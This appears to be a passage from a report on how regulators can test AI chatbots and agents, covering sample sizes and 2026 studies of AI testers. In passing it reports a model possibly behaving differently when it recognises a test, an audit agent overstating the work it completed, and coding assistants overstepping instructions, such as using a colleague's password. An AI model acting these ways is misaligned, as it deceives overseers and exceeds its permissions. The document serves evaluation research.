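When many sites share one system, the regulator can test the system instead of each site. If 100 landlords use the same leasing assistant with the same settings, 2,995 tests can cover all of them, whereas 100 separate assistants would need almost 300,000.

Testers can also concentrate on risky requests. Suppose that 5 percent of requests produce 90 percent of a chatbot's failures, perhaps because they involve a death or a disputed bill. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the rate among these requests is 18 in 1,000, and 165 tests have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. That takes 55 hours instead of 1,000. But those tests don't measure the failure rate among the other requests, so somebody should test a random sample of them in case the regulator has misjudged where the risk is.

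If a service is updated monthly, a regulator could run the full set of tests after one update a year and 299 tests after each of the other 11. This would take about 2,100 hours a year, compared with 12,000 for running the full set every month. The smaller set would rule out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher, but that may be enough to catch an update that has gone badly wrong.

Some tests need very little human time. An ordinary program without any AI can send a chatbot thousands of questions that people have written and save the replies. If the right answer is a price or a plain yes or no, the same program can mark the replies. This works less well when the chatbot asks questions back, because the program can't answer questions that nobody expected.

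### Failures that random tests don't reach

Random testing protects customers only if the tests resemble what customers do. In an invented example, an airline's chatbot miscalculates refunds whenever the customer paid in one currency and wants the money in another. This happens with 1 in 50 real customers but only 1 in 10,000 of the testers' requests, because the testers all have local bank cards. In 2,995 tests, there is a 74 percent chance that no request involves two currencies. The testers would then believe they had ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 when the real rate was 20 times higher.

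*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem mathematically for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If testers can expect to meet the condition about once at most, they cannot reliably estimate the failure rate from questions and answers alone. In the worst case, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove this limit. These results don't show that any particular service has such a fault, but they are a strong argument against treating a clean set of tests as proof of safety, especially as the hidden condition could be whether the model recognises a test.

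The paper recommends other safeguards, including monitoring the system in use. For the airline, that could mean reading complaints and checking a random sample of real refunds. Complaints are particularly useful for finding faults that arise in conditions few customers encounter. If a fault affects 1 customer in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to rule it out, but in a service with 10 million customers, about 100 people would have reason to complain.

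### AI agents that pose as users

An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate a website by itself, could carry out many more tests than people can. The largest example so far is *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the social network X chooses posts for different users. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, home, education and political views taken from American survey categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o model then played each persona on many accounts, reading posts and deciding whether to like them, follow the author, open the replies or move on.

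Within each persona, some accounts gave X a different age, a name that suggested a different gender, or an internet address in a different place, while the instructions to the model stayed the same. This is close to a matched-pair test in which both testers have the same personality, which is impossible to arrange with people. Each account was meant to browse for ten minutes eight times a day, half the time in X's personalised feed and half in a feed of the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

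The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but X's verification checks stopped many at registration, and 826 went into use in November 2024. The researchers logged 243,259 actions over 9,733 account-days. The paper doesn't give a dollar cost, but people would have needed up to 13,000 hours to do the same browsing.

Toxic posts were 39 percent more common in the personalised feed than in the other one, with a margin of error from 14 to 70 percent. Right-leaning posts were 23 percent more common, while left-leaning ones showed no clear change. Toxic posts were 80 percent more common for left-leaning personas but showed no significant increase for right-leaning personas.

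Changing the age, gender or location had little effect on average. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither was after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the effects differed between personas by more than chance would explain. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected if X ignored these traits. The researchers rightly treat this result as exploratory, since it doesn't show which of the 26 effects are real. Still, it suggests that an average can hide unequal treatment here too, as it did with sex in the study of large American employers.

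The agents did not behave much like people. They opened the replies to 57 percent of posts and followed only 13 authors in the whole experiment. Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters little when they compare accounts with the same persona, because the accounts being compared have the same habits. This argument is convincing for the effects of age, gender and location, but less so for the size of the gap between the two feeds, because X's system learns from what users do and might show other posts to someone who rarely opens replies. All the accounts were also new, and the study took place just after a presidential election.

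### What an AI auditor costs and misses

A study of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, does give a cost. California law lets people ask brokers what information they hold about them, but some websites make this difficult with "dark patterns", designs that mislead or obstruct the user. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 through the request process at 456 brokers. The agent stopped before submitting anything. It looked for eight kinds of dark pattern at an average cost of about $0.52 per broker, or less than $250 in all.

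The researchers compared the agent's results with those of people who had already examined 100 of the sites. On sites where it completed the process, the agent found 74 percent of the patterns that people had found, and people had also found 88 percent of the patterns it reported. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 6 percent. The detection rate was 100 percent for distracting visual elements but only about 40 percent for hidden information, the lowest of any type and an obvious weakness in an inspector.

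The true detection rate is probably lower than 74 percent. The agent completed the process at only 87 of the 100 sites, and the researchers left the other 13 out of the calculation. If dark patterns were equally common at those sites, the agent found about 65 percent of them overall. Some of the examples in its instructions also came from the same 100 sites, which may have made the test easier. On the other hand, what counts as a dark pattern is partly a matter of opinion, and the two people who judged the sites agreed only moderately until they discussed their differences.

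Across all 456 sites, the agent completed 81 percent of the processes. About a quarter of the failures came from security barriers such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Sun and colleagues chose not to evade these barriers, but Morosini and colleagues disguised their agents with humanlike pauses and local internet addresses. A regulator with legal powers to test covertly could defend such a disguise more easily than a charity.

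The agent also overstated how much it had examined. It reported completing 95 of the 100 processes, but the researchers accepted only 87 after stricter checks. Sun and colleagues recommend that agents flag possible problems and people decide the borderline cases.

### AI customers are a poor imitation of people

A person locked out of an account may be angry, leave out the important detail and change their mind halfway through. AI models playing customers are usually more cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 AI models played customers of the same AI assistant in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order.

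The AI customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake, which raised the assistant's success rate. The best model scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to human customers, while groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. AI customers also rated the service too generously. Models that were better overall were not reliably better at imitating customers.

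*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with AI customers can understate or overstate how well an assistant serves real people. On the hardest shopping tasks, the assistant never succeeded with AI customers but succeeded with 31 percent of Americans. On moderately difficult ones, it succeeded with 60 percent of AI customers but only 39 percent of Americans. A regulator therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the customer also moved the same assistant's overall success rate from 67 to 76 percent.

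The AI customers also represented some people less well than others. The assistant succeeded with 51 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results for AI and human customers differed by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Testing with AI customers would therefore be less accurate for the group that got worse service.

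In both studies people acted out written tasks, so real customers might behave differently again. The researchers also used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may be more realistic, but a regulator should compare them with human testers before relying on them.

One way to make AI testers more realistic is to have them continue real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took records of people working with AI coding assistants, cut each one off partway, and had an AI model continue as the user. They were testing whether the assistants would exceed their instructions, for example by using a colleague's password. They ran 900 tests across 100 sessions, three situations and three assistants.

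Another AI model compared 90 of these conversations with other real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the continued conversations 42 percent of the time and the original sessions 43 percent, so the added part barely reduced their realism. It chose conversations written entirely by an AI model only 29 percent of the time. In five of the 900 tests, the assistant raised the possibility that the situation was artificial, but it never stated outright that it was in a test.

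This is promising for services whose regulator can obtain real conversations. But the evidence is weaker than it appears, because an AI model decided what looked real. The model may have missed signs that a person would notice, or that the assistants noticed but didn't mention. Lim and Neo also studied programmers, who may be easier to imitate than a worried customer with a leaking roof.

### Where people have to check the AI

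AI testers can hold thousands of conversations, but the evidence then depends on AI again. If a tester's AI model misreads the clause about water damage in the same way as the insurer's system in the earlier example, it will mark wrongly rejected claims as correctly rejected, and the agreement between the two systems will look like confirmation. How much this matters depends on which part of the testing programme the AI model carries out.

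Using AI to help choose targets does little harm, provided that people control part of the choice. An AI model can sort 50,000 complaints by subject and suggest which insurers to test. If it overlooks complaints in unusual language, some bad insurers will escape attention, so the regulator should choose a fixed share of its targets at random, which an ordinary random number generator can do.

AI models can also help to write the testers' scripts, for example by rephrasing a question about a burst pipe in 50 ways. A person should read a random sample of these, because a small change can alter the correct answer. An insurer may cover a pipe that burst suddenly but not one that leaked for months. People should decide the correct answers before any test begins, as the panel of Dutch doctors did. If the AI model supplies the answers, services will be judged against its misreadings.

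AI agents are suitable for holding large numbers of routine test conversations. Human testers should repeat a random share of them so that the regulator can see whether people and AI agents get different results. If language or disability affects how a group uses a service, members of that group should do the testing. An AI imitation of an elderly customer, for example, may mainly reflect what the model has learned about elderly people.

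Ordinary software can save the full conversation, so keeping the record does not require AI. An AI summary should never replace the full transcript, because nobody could later check what the summary left out.

A shared mistake can do the most damage in scoring. Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 tests, 30 of them because it misunderstands the water damage clause. An AI scorer with the same misunderstanding finds only the other 20 and reports an error rate of 2 percent instead of 5. If a claims expert re-marks a random 100 of the 980 answers that the AI scorer marked correct, she has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 30. She should mark the answers before seeing the AI scorer's marks.

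A person should write the final summary, because it takes a few hours at most and determines whether the regulator investigates the insurer. Ordinary software can calculate the totals, and an AI model can correct the grammar, but somebody who has read many of the conversations should decide what the results mean.

### One mixed design

Suppose a regulator wants to test this insurer's chatbot with about 200 hours of human work. The regulator uses its legal powers to obtain the chatbot's logs and draws 4,000 real requests from them at random. AI agents send these requests to the chatbot with the personal details changed. Human testers make a random 300 of the same requests in their own words. An AI scorer marks the agents' conversations using a guide written by insurance claims experts, and people mark the human testers' conversations.

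Suppose the chatbot gives the agents 80 wrong answers, or 2 percent. Suppose also that the AI scorer catches 75 percent of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 6 percent of right ones, rates similar to those of the agent that examined data brokers. It would flag 60 wrong answers and about 235 right ones. People would then check all 295, plus a random 400 of the 3,705 answers that the scorer accepted.

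| Task | Number | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write the marking guide | 1 | 40 |
| AI agents hold conversations | 4,000 | 0 |
| Human testers hold and mark conversations | 300 | 100 |
| People check answers the AI scorer rejected | 295 | 25 |
| People check answers the AI scorer accepted | 400 | 33 |

The scorer missed 20 wrong answers, so people should find about two of them in the 400 checks. Finding two would suggest about 19 missed errors in all, with a range of 2 to 67. Adding the 60 confirmed errors gives an estimated error rate of 2 percent, with a range of 1.6 to 3.2 percent. Without the 400 checks, the regulator could not estimate how many errors the scorer had missed.

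Now suppose the human testers get 18 wrong answers out of 300, or 6 percent, which puts the true rate probably between about 4 and 9 percent. The chatbot probably gives more wrong answers to people than to AI agents, and the regulator should publish the error rate from the human tests. The agents' conversations are still useful because they provide 60 confirmed errors, enough to show which clauses the chatbot gets wrong. If the human testers had found no errors in their 300 conversations, those conversations alone would have ruled out an error rate of 1 percent or more. If the conversations had been divided equally among three groups of customers, they would have ruled out only rates of about 3 percent or more in each group.

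The whole design takes 198 hours of human work, compared with more than 1,400 if people held all 4,300 conversations. At $0.52 each, the agents' conversations would cost about $2,100. If the agents failed to finish 19 percent of them, as they did with the data brokers' websites, people would need about 250 more hours to complete them. The regulator shouldn't leave those conversations out, because customers may also get stuck on the requests that agents can't complete.

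### Services that somebody has to visit

An AI agent can't tell whether a restaurant's fridge is cold, because it can only read the fridge's sensor, which the restaurant owns and a cook could have moved to the coldest shelf. An inspector has to open the door and use their own thermometer. If an AI system orders the food, plans the cleaning and writes the hygiene records, the regulator can test the ordering system from an office, but it still has to send somebody to see whether the floor is clean.

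Some AI-run services also act on the physical world. Suppose a care home uses cameras and an AI system to detect falls and call a nurse. An inspector could lie down on a bedroom floor and time how long help takes to arrive. Ten successful tests would rule out only a failure rate of 26 percent or more. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent or more would take 59 successful tests. A healthy inspector who lies down carefully may also not look like a frail resident who falls, so the inspector could compare the system's alerts with hospital records, which would reveal some of the real falls the system had missed.

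Sharing a system saves fewer test visits for care homes than it does for chatbots. A hundred homes may use the same software, but one may have a camera behind a wardrobe and another may have too few nurses at night to answer the alarm. Tests at one home can show whether the software recognises a fall, but not whether anybody comes to help at the other 99.
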